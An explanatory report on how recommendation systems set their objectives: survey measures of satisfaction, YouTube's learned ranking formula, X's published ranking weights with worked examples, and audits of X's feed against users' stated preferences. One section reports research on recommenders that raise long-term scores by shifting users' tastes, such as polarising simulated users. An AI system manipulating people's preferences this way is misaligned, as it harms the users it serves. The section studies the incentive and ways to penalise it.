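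Their data included more than two million rated interactions. People often gave quite different ratings to items they had completed to the same extent, so the surveys added information beyond completion. In a live test, the new system produced more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones. Likes also rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although the researchers had not directly optimised for any of these.

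People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 frequent viewers, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 1,000 occasional viewers, of whom 40% are satisfied. The true average is 60%. If 4% of the frequent viewers and 1% of the occasional ones respond, the platform receives 50 answers, 36 of them positive, and estimates satisfaction at 72%.

A common correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each answer by one divided by the probability of receiving it. Here a frequent viewer's answer counts 25 times and an occasional viewer's 100 times, which brings the estimate back to 60%. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that ranking with predictions corrected for response rates increased satisfaction in live tests. *USM* (2024) uses the same correction, with a model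 that predicts whether a person will submit each type of survey after a video.

The correction works only for differences the model can detect. If two viewers look identical in the data but the annoyed one is more likely to answer, the satisfaction estimate will still be too low. People also rate only videos they chose to watch, so the model has to extrapolate to the rest.

What a survey measures also depends on when people answer it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses a single question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and lets people answer that they are uncertain. The paper treats the answers as a measure of immediate experience. A survey like this can't record that someone went to bed two hours late and regretted it the next morning.

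### Short-term use and long-term retention

Companies have a commercial reason to use these other signals if doing so keeps people coming back. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention compared with showing posts in roughly chronological order. Platform staff also thought that actions requiring more effort or intent mattered more for retention. For example, a long comment tends to be a better sign than a short one, and following an account or bookmarking a post is a particularly good sign.

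The evidence for adding measures of quality is fairly good. YouTube once lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Goodrow, perhaps describing the same test in a 2021 post, mentions only a 0.5% increase over two and a half months. A two-week test would probably have made the worse version look better, as with Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality terms.

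The evidence that surveys increase retention is weaker. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items, and several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues say in their abstract that surveys can increase retention, but in the body they say they know of no clear public evidence for it. A correlation could also arise because people who already like a platform both rate its content highly and return more often.

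Surveys can improve quality even if they don't affect retention. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Direct complaints help too, although few people make them. In 2022, Facebook added negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to a model that predicted dislikes. The "worth your time" score rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

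Survey results also reflect the preferences of whoever writes the questions. Staff can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting something controversial. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the survey wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

In its 2025 report *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, proposed that platforms design feeds for long-term user value, which it ties to people's considered preferences. To address the problem of short tests, it also proposed that platforms check the effects in long-running experiments.

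### Learning the formula

By 2024 YouTube had stopped tuning a fixed formula for many of its recommendations. Wu and colleagues describe a system that instead learns how to combine predictions of a viewer's short-term behaviour to maximise satisfaction over time. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

The model assumes that a viewer looks down a list and, at each video, clicks on it, leaves or moves on to the next. It ranks videos by

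score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

Lift is the future satisfaction the system expects if the viewer clicks, minus what it expects if they leave the list. The system subtracts the second amount because someone who leaves may soon find a good video elsewhere on YouTube. When the engineers removed this subtraction, satisfaction from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2% but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, so a team judged only on the watch page would have kept the change.

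The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a better model of clicking and leaving added another 0.66%. Engineers still choose secondary goals and set a minimum for each, while the system adjusts the weights to meet those minimums. "Long-term" has a limited meaning here, since the system learns from the past few days of viewing. The experiments lasted on the order of a week, so they can't establish whether people were more satisfied months later.

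In public statements in 2026, YouTube described combining several signals whose weights vary by person and device. OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026), which summarises a YouTube programme for video makers from September, lists click-through rate, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys. According to PPC Land, Beaupré, a YouTube director, told an interviewer that watch time might matter more on a television, while a like might reveal more on a phone, where it takes less effort. Search Engine Journal reports that he has also described the aim as understanding how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". These statements identify satisfaction as the goal, but outsiders can't tell from them how much watch time YouTube would give up for it.

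### When changing the viewer raises the score

A system that maximises satisfaction over time can succeed by finding videos that suit a person, or by changing the person so that they are easier to satisfy. For example, a viewer might get 0.7 points of satisfaction from an evening of chess videos and 0.5 from an evening of celebrity gossip, but develop a taste for gossip after three evenings of it and get 0.9 from then on. Ten evenings of chess add up to 7.0 points, while ten of gossip add up to 7.8. A system that plans one evening at a time would recommend chess, but one that maximises the ten-evening total would recommend gossip.

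Surveys don't remove this incentive, because the viewer would honestly report enjoying the gossip. But ten evenings of gossip are worth only 5.0 by the tastes the viewer started with. It is hard to say which tastes should count, because people also learn to love things they are later glad to have discovered. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) treats influence on users' interests as something a recommender can use well. In its simulation, satisfaction depends entirely on an item's quality, so the system can do better by moving people towards topics with better items.

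Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the incentive as a risk in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which examines learning systems that can improve their results by changing the people or data they will encounter later. They found that the incentive can stay hidden while training rewards only immediate success, then appear when a second process selects systems by their performance over a longer period. In a toy model of content recommendation, systems trained this way performed better by changing their users. They proposed moving systems between groups of users during training so that they don't benefit from changes they caused.

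Evans and Kasirzadeh call a related problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They simulated a political content recommender that learned from long-term engagement. The recommender showed polarising material early, which made the simulated users easier to satisfy later.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to limit how recommenders change users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They train a model on past behaviour to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. They then penalise the recommender for moving preferences outside a range that designers consider safe, for example one based on how preferences would change without its influence. In simulations, this avoided manipulation while keeping users engaged. But designers still have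 to decide which changes are acceptable, and nobody can directly observe how a real person's tastes would have developed without recommendations.

All three papers demonstrate the incentive with simulated users, whose preferences change according to rules the researchers chose, so they don't establish that YouTube's recommender changes people in this way. The system described by Wu and colleagues maximises future reward, so the incentive could exist in principle. However, it learns from only a few days of data and has roughly ten thousand parameters, which is tiny for a neural network, so it may be unable to detect slow changes in taste. Wu and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than changes in viewers' preferences, so their results don't settle whether the system causes such changes.

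People's choices can also shift without any such incentive. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that recommenders mostly learn from quick, emotional reactions, then show people more of whatever provoked them. Her argument is largely conceptual, but she cites MusicLab, an experiment in which real people rated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs became far more popular than the rest, and these hits varied widely between groups that had started out the same. The ranking only counted downloads and was not rewarded for changing what people chose.

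## The ranking weights that X has published

X published its ranking weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in August 2026. By contrast, outsiders know Facebook's old weights because an employee leaked them, and YouTube's engineers explain their formula without giving its numbers.

### Four releases

In March 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code on GitHub. The main code set every ranking weight to zero by default, according to ernests in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The real values were in a separate repository, in a text file that documented the ranking model. An analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute described them as the first engagement formula that a major platform had published. Twitter soon changed some of the values. According to CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, a reply had apparently counted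 as much as 27 reposts before the change, and counted as much as 13.5 after it.

Twitter withheld the trained models, many of their inputs and all the data. People searching the code for political bias found a label called "author_is_republican", but Fortune (2023) reported that the code didn't show what the company did with it.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version of the code within a week and every four weeks after that, according to PPC Land (2026). X released the code on 20 January and the next major update on 15 May. The January code showed that X multiplied 19 predictions by weights and added up the results, and that the weights for blocking, muting and reporting were negative. It didn't include the sizes of the weights, so readers could tell that a likely report lowers a post's score, but not by how much compared with a likely like. X also left out a file that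 adjusted the scores after the sum, as noted on skills.sh, a site of instructions for AI coding tools.

The May release added a version of the system that outsiders could run, a service that analyses the content of posts, and the code that places adverts. X still withheld the weights, as Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* noted. OpenTweet, a company that sells tools for posting on X, told its readers that the system now learned its weights instead of using hand-set ones. But Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, found that the code still contained the hand-tuned sum, with 22 weighted actions. The confusion is understandable, because X had said that it removed every hand-designed feature. A feature is an input the model uses to make a prediction, such as an author's follower count. The system applies the weights afterwards to set how much each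 prediction counts.

X published the weights on 13 August, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than the one before. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), says the release also included the filters, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code X uses to train and run its main model. X withheld the trained parameters of the live model, the instructions it gives to the AI that reads posts, the advertising auction and several of the cutoffs in its filters.

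### Phoenix and its weights

The main model, Phoenix, searches for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and its transformer predicts the viewer's reactions to every candidate post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions per post. Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when someone refreshes the feed.

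Phoenix learns its predictions from people's past actions, while the weights are constants in a configuration file. The table compares the main August weights with those of 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists the 2023 weights, as does PostEverywhere, another company that sells posting tools.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
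| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Send in a direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Click on the post | 10 to 11, for a click that led to a long visit or more engagement | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | not listed | 0.004 |
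| "Not interested" | −74, together with mutes and blocks | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74, as above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74, as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, similarly wrote in a post on X, quoted by 404 Media, that the site had once set its ranking to favour replies but no longer did. The two columns are still hard to compare exactly because their weights multiply the predictions of different models. If Phoenix predicts more replies than the 2023 model did, a smaller weight could give replies just as much influence.

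All the weights in the table are for user actions, and none is for an answer to the survey that X sometimes puts in the feed at position 12. On the published evidence, X's formula is closer to Facebook's in 2018 than to the one YouTube describes, which gives a large role to users' satisfaction, as measured by surveys.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

Within hours of the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post." OpenTweet had made the same mistake with the 2023 weights when it calculated that a post with 100 likes would score lower than one with four replies that the author had answered.

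The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, but both readings treat them as points for things that have already happened. A post can therefore lose points for a likely report before anyone has reported it, and a post with fifty reports might lose almost nothing for a viewer unlike the people who reported it.

X explained this in a comment it added to the code on 14 August. The predicted probability of a report is on average more than 1,000 times lower than that of a like, so with a weight as small as a like's it would have no effect on the ranking. For example, if a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts 0.0117. The report term is a little under half the size of the like term, even though its weight is 468 times as large.

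The same arithmetic explains part of the weight of 20 on copied links, which is 40 times the weight on likes. People copy links much less often than they like posts, and some of the extra weight only makes up for that. The published numbers don't show how much is for rarity and how much is because X values a copied link more.

According to X's comments in the code, a negative reaction mainly affects what the system shows to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. People who follow a link from a group chat to bury a post with reports therefore shouldn't affect its ranking in this way. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or the data that X uses to train its models, neither of which the formula covers.

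### A worked example

The probabilities here are invented, and the weights are X's from August. Post A is a pleasant photo that many people would like and few would reply to. Post B is an argumentative opinion.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 0.02 | 0.1000 |
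| Quote | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.0200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.000005 | −0.0012 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.051** | | **0.100** |

Post B scores about twice as much as post A, although the viewer is less than a third as likely to like it, twice as likely to dismiss it and ten times as likely to report it. Its lead depends on replies, without which A would score 0.031 and B almost nothing. Cutting the reply weight from 5 to 0.5 would reverse the order, with A scoring 0.033 and B 0.010. The two posts would tie at a reply weight of about 1.95.

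As with Facebook's comments, the formula doesn't distinguish a friendly reply from an insult. The negative weights partly make up for this, but only when people who dislike a post are likely to dismiss, mute, block or report it. Someone who writes a furious reply but takes none of those actions adds to the post's score.

### What happens after the sum

X adjusts the scores in several ways before showing the feed. Most of these adjustments are hand-written rules, and they can matter as much as the weights.

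One of them applies inside the sum. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. In the example, if the viewer and the author of A follow each other, A's score rises from 0.051 to 0.111 and overtakes B's. The bonus depends on the predicted chance of a reply, so a close friend's post that the viewer would enjoy but never answer gains almost nothing. X had made a related change in July, when it began to favour replies from people the viewer follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

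If the sum is negative, X rescales it to fall within a narrow band just above zero. Posts in the band keep their order but rank below every post whose sum was positive. The rescaling also stops later penalties, which multiply scores by numbers below one, from raising negative scores. Without it, a penalty of 0.25 would raise a score of −0.04 to −0.01.

X then gives some new authors a chance to reach people. A new author's posts have little history for a model to learn from, and nobody can react to a post that the system never shows. In August, X could lift one post at a time to around position 15 or 16 if the post was less than a day old and had fewer than 1,000 impressions, and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Some of the settings varied between experimental groups of users.

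To stop one person filling the feed, X lowers the score of each further post by the same author. For an author's post number n in the feed, the multiplier is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. If B is its author's third post, its score drops to 0.044 and A ranks first.

X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. B would still rank first, with 0.075, if the viewer didn't follow its author, but if it were also that author's second post, it would fall to 0.047, behind A. X applies the same multiplier to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows, so only original posts from those accounts are exempt.

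The last ranking step increases variety among roughly the top 150 posts. It uses a determinantal point process, a method for choosing a set of items that are good individually and different from each other. In the standard version, the value of a pair of posts is proportional to 1 − s², where s measures their similarity from 0 to 1. Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 have 19% of the value they would have if unrelated. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much scores count relative to variety, and it was 0.65 in August. After choosing the set, the system sorts it by score again.

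X then applies a separate set of visibility rules to decide whether to show each post, hide it behind a warning or drop it. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares to replace those it drops. The rules are stricter for posts by authors the reader doesn't follow, which go through 26 additional checks. One of these uses a spam detector tuned for high recall, so it catches most spam but also flags many innocent posts. X accepts that error when recommending posts to people who don't follow the author, but not when it would hide posts from followers. This can explain why some authors suddenly stop reaching new readers while their followers keep reacting.

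Some of these rules serve people other than the viewer. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazil's electoral law. X also rearranges posts after ranking so that adverts appear only beside content it considers safe for brands, which means an advertiser's preference can override the order that Phoenix and the weights produced.

### Changes up to December

X kept changing the weights after August. The most detailed record is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread in which an X user called Mick goes through each release with the help of an AI model. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10%, which looks more like engineers adjusting the value by hand than a system learning it from data.

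The latest change made the penalty for "not interested" heavier than it was the week before, as Mick says, but relative to a like it is still lighter than in August. The weight of a like has risen since then from 0.5 to 0.708, and only the ratios between weights affect the order of the sums. The "not interested" penalty fell from 86 likes to 79. The weights on mutes, blocks and reports stayed the same, so they also fell relative to likes, and the well-known figure of 468 likes became 331. If the other weights in the example didn't change, A would now score 0.066 and B 0.094, a much smaller gap than in August.

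X also expanded its push for new posts to accounts with up to 50,000 followers. It now tries these posts on strangers only if those people read the post's language.

The biggest change concerns posts that fish for reactions, which are easier to write when the formula is public, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis warned in 2023. After the August release, the trade publication Social Media Today told its readers that the best way to reach more people was to get users to copy and share links. Secrecy is only a partial defence, since publishers on Facebook adapted to its score without seeing the weights, but learning a formula from traffic figures is slower than reading it.

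On 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off. An AI spam check based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, applies the labels to posts from accounts of any size. By early December the system was looking up the labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it built a feed. According to X's description, a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies. In the example, B would fall from 0.100 to 0.0001.

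Mick couldn't confirm that the labels had taken effect, because the last switch is missing from the public code. He thinks it is on, since X would have little reason to look up 200 labels and ignore them. That is a sensible guess, but even a careful reader of the code can't tell whether X is applying a rule that could remove most of a post's score.

The labels address a weakness in the formula. The formula uses predicted replies as a proxy for interest in a conversation, but a post that says "reply YES if you agree" raises the prediction without starting a conversation. Lowering the reply weight can't fix this, because it would penalise sincere posts as well. A label can target only reply bait, if the model applying it can distinguish bait from sincere questions. X hasn't published the instructions that Grok follows, so outsiders can't see how it makes that distinction.

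X has already had to correct a similar rule. It used automatic labels to limit people who send quick replies to strangers or post AI-written replies, but the labels could also limit someone answering a person who had replied to them. In late November X exempted replies to posts that mention the replying user by name, and in December it exempted answers to people who had replied first. Before the December change, one of X's software tests had required that those answers not be exempt.

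The December code included another rule, but it was switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity". People repost things that make them angry without liking them, but they might also repost a flood warning without liking it.

X may also give more weight to reading. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. In the August formula, a predicted 125 seconds of viewing counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. By December X had added a prediction of whether someone would finish a video, but gave it a weight of zero.

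### What outsiders can check

The published code lets outsiders test popular theories about the feed. Mick found no score that uses hashtags, although many people believe they help a post, and bookmarks have a weight of zero. Because X updates the file, outsiders can also date changes that they once had to guess at. With the August release, X introduced "Under the Hood", a tool that lets users in a trial group download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes an interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that its engineers would consider code submitted by the public, but X still decides what to accept.

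Nobody outside X can confirm that the live system uses the published code and settings. Several Slashdot commenters complained about this, and one expected the general code to be genuine but doubted the adjustable numbers. Those numbers are the easiest part to change, because X reads them while the system is running and engineers can alter them without installing new code. In July Musk promised to publish the company's entire code and invite third parties to check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The third parties would need access to X's servers and would have to keep checking for as long as the settings keep changing.

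Even a perfect match would leave Phoenix hard to interpret. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the 2026 code less transparent than it first appears. Readers of the 2023 code could find a suspicious label and ask what it was for, but a bias that a transformer has learned from past behaviour has no label or line of code to find. PPC Land gives the example of posts with links to other sites. X doesn't need a rule against them, because someone who follows a link and leaves can't then like or reply to the post. The model learns to predict fewer reactions to such posts, and they rank lower. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and testing it would require the live model or a large sample of real feeds.

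X has published its predictions and weights but not its launch tests, which are the third place where a platform sets its objective. The August code includes a way to withhold chosen posts from chosen viewers for experiments, but no results or measure of success. X raised the weight on "not interested" four times in four months, and readers can't tell from the weights whether it was trying to show people fewer posts they dislike, to keep them on the app for longer, or both.

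## Audits comparing X's ranking with what users say they want

Researchers outside X can't see its launch tests, but they can collect the posts X picks for someone and compare them with what that person says they want. Two teams have done this, one by asking people about individual tweets and the other by asking about their values.

### Ranked tweets against recent ones

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter conducted in February 2023, a month before the site first published its weights. The researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement-ranked feed, while an overlay kept the participant from reading them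 early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

Participants then rated all the tweets from both lists in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and reported how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged which way the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like this one, answering yes, no or indifferent. People could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 usable sets of answers.

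Milli and colleagues used the last question to build a third feed. They scored each yes as 1, each indifferent as 0 and each no as −1, then kept the ten highest-scoring of a person's roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. For a fourth feed, they also subtracted half a point from any tweet hostile to its author's political opponents. The table compares these feeds with the chronological one, using effect sizes from their supplement. The effects are in standard deviations, which here measure how much chronological feeds vary from person to person.

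| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's view of their own opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
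| Reader wants such tweets (all) | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political) | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |

The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and most of them held. They expected Twitter's ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, but readers felt more of all four emotions. They had reasoned that platforms test their rankings for whether people come back, so a successful ranking ought to put people in a good mood.

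An effect of 0.47 is large for a change in ranking, but most tweets in both feeds expressed little or no anger. The average anger rating rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means "slightly" and 4 means "extremely". The difference is easier to see among political tweets. In an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of the political tweets Twitter chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%.

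Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall, and they rated the political ones lower. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average answer for political tweets was 0.47 in Twitter's ranking and 0.52 in the chronological feed, and participants still said yes to the ranked political tweets far more often than no.

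### The hostility people didn't mind

The stated-preference feed was bound to score higher in the last two rows of the table, because those rows are based on the same answers used to choose its tweets. The other rows are more informative and show that the feed was much less angry than Twitter's and made readers happier.

The stated-preference feed reduced hostility partly by showing people less from their political opponents. Almost all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the side the reader opposed made up 34% of political tweets in Twitter's feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. The stated-preference feed also had the smallest share of tweets from the other side, whereas Twitter's ranking had raised that share from 11% of political tweets to 16%. This increase could explain part of the low rating for Twitter's political tweets, since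 some readers may have objected to the politics more than the anger.

The hostility penalty cut the 34% to 17% and satisfied people's stated preferences just as well. The penalty was half a point, too little to push a tweet someone wanted below one they felt indifferent about, so it only changed the order of tweets to which a reader had given the same answer. But the researchers added the goal of reducing hostility towards readers' opponents, which readers hadn't asked for.

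An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as by reflex. If so, asking them to reflect won't remove this preference.

The stated-preference results are exploratory and come from a small pool of tweets. Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of them, so polite tweets from the other political side may have been scarce. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall, and 77% of them leaned left. Nobody used the new feeds for as long as a week, so the audit can't show whether people would have come back to them or what authors would have written to suit them.

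### Comparing feeds with people's values

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users of X with what X promoted. The study recruited them in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

They used a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who lists 19 basic values that people in many cultures recognise. A value in this sense is a general standard for what is good, such as caring for others or being free to choose one's own actions. It applies at work, at home and in politics, which distinguishes it from an attitude to one particular thing. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, explain that Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values support each other and opposite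 ones conflict, so someone who puts achievement first will sometimes have to put caring second. The 19 values form four groups:

| Group | Examples | Effect on promotion by X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to change | independent thought, novelty, pleasure | +0.034 |
| Conservation | tradition, following rules, a secure society | +0.133 |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, dominance, wealth | −0.036 |
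| Self-transcendence | caring, dependability, protecting nature | −0.054 |

The researchers trained a language model on human judgements to score how strongly each post expressed each value, using a method that allows for people disagreeing about what a post expresses. For posts from accounts a person followed, they then estimated how each value affected X's promotion of a post into the For You feed. A positive number in the table means X favoured posts expressing those values. The comparison excluded posts from accounts the person didn't follow, which also appear in For You.

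To measure alignment, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how much each person cared about them, then compared that ranking with other rankings of the same values. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values X amplified.

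These correlations can be converted into gaps between a value's places on two lists. For 19 values without ties, the average squared gap is 60 × (1 − correlation). The square root of that average gives a typical gap of 6.5 places for followed accounts and 8.3 for X's amplification, compared with 7.7 for unrelated lists. X's ranking therefore leaned slightly away from people's values. But it started from posts that broadly matched those values, so a negative correlation for amplification doesn't mean that the For You feed as a whole opposed them.

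### The difference between the parties

Press coverage focused mostly on the result for Democrats. Their values had a correlation of −0.229 with X's amplification, compared with −0.041 for Republicans. In a second preregistered study, the figures were −0.199 and +0.037. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that X serves more ragebait to Democrats, but the study scored posts for values and did not measure how angry they made people.

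Epstein and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because Democrats reply to argue with posts they disagree with, and X counts the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. X's 2023 formula gave replies a large weight, so even a few could affect the ranking. The values in posts that Democrats replied to had a correlation of −0.070 with their own values, compared with +0.056 for Republicans.

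This evidence is thin. Only 149 of the 1,023 people whose viewing the extension recorded for a day supplied usable likes, reposts or replies. Of their 961 engagements, about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Likes and reposts correlated positively with people's values in both parties, with correlations between 0.222 and 0.408. These figures don't support Stanford HAI's report that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers call for a larger experiment to test their explanation.

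The gap could also arise without replies. Epstein and colleagues seem to have used a single set of amplification estimates for all users. If so, the gap reflects differences in what Democrats and Republicans value, and X could produce it by favouring conservative posts for everyone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found such a pattern, with right-leaning content amplified by 22.3% for left-leaning users and 24.5% for right-leaning ones. Nature Asia (2026) describes a field experiment in which X's algorithm also showed more conservative posts.

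The AI-agent audit found that X amplified toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning users but had no clear effect on it for right-leaning ones, which fits the explanation based on replies better. In the post that 404 Media quoted, X's former head of product, Bier, also named predicted replies as the largest cause of the ragebait people saw. He wrote that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data, and the August weights show only a fourfold increase.

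### A user with two selves

The audits do not explain why people spend more time with a feed they rate hardly any higher. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a model in which each user has an impulsive self, which responds to whatever is appealing at the moment, and a reflective self, which judges whether the time was well spent. In the model, the user's welfare is the reflective self's judgement. The platform wants to maximise this welfare but can observe only behaviour, which both selves influence. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site attributes the problem to platforms' reliance on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Even a company with no interest in advertising revenue could make this mistake.

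A simplified version shows how the problem arises. Suppose that:

- each worthwhile post gives the reflective self a value of v
- the user could spend the same time on something else worth W, which is less than v
- after each worthwhile post, there is a probability q that the feed has another
- once the worthwhile posts run out, the impulsive self reads one more worthless post with probability p, and faces the same choice after each one

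The average visit then has

posts = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

and gives the user

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first fraction in each formula comes from worthwhile posts and the second from posts the user reads only on impulse. Raising either q or p makes the visit longer. But raising q increases welfare, while raising p reduces it. Here are some made-up cases with v = 3 and W = 1:

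| | Original feed | Better posts | More tempting feed | Even more tempting feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| p | 50% | 50% | 86% | 92% |
| Worthwhile posts | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts read on impulse | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| **Posts per visit** | **6** | **11** | **11** | **17** |
| **Welfare per visit** | **9** | **19** | **4** | **−2** |

Better posts and a more tempting feed both lengthen the visit from 6 posts to 11. A launch test that counted posts would score them equally, although better posts double the user's welfare and the more tempting feed cuts it by more than half. With the most tempting feed, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting. If the reflective self can foresee this and decides whether to open the app, the user quits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' full model, engagement can also rise steadily with each change until people suddenly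 leave.

Whether more engagement is good for people depends on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with refilling bowls at a party. Guests who keep emptying the salad bowl probably want more salad, but guests who keep emptying the chip bowl may wish the host would take it away. On a video site, the most-viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one, but views don't indicate quality for clickbait.

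### The case for trusting behaviour

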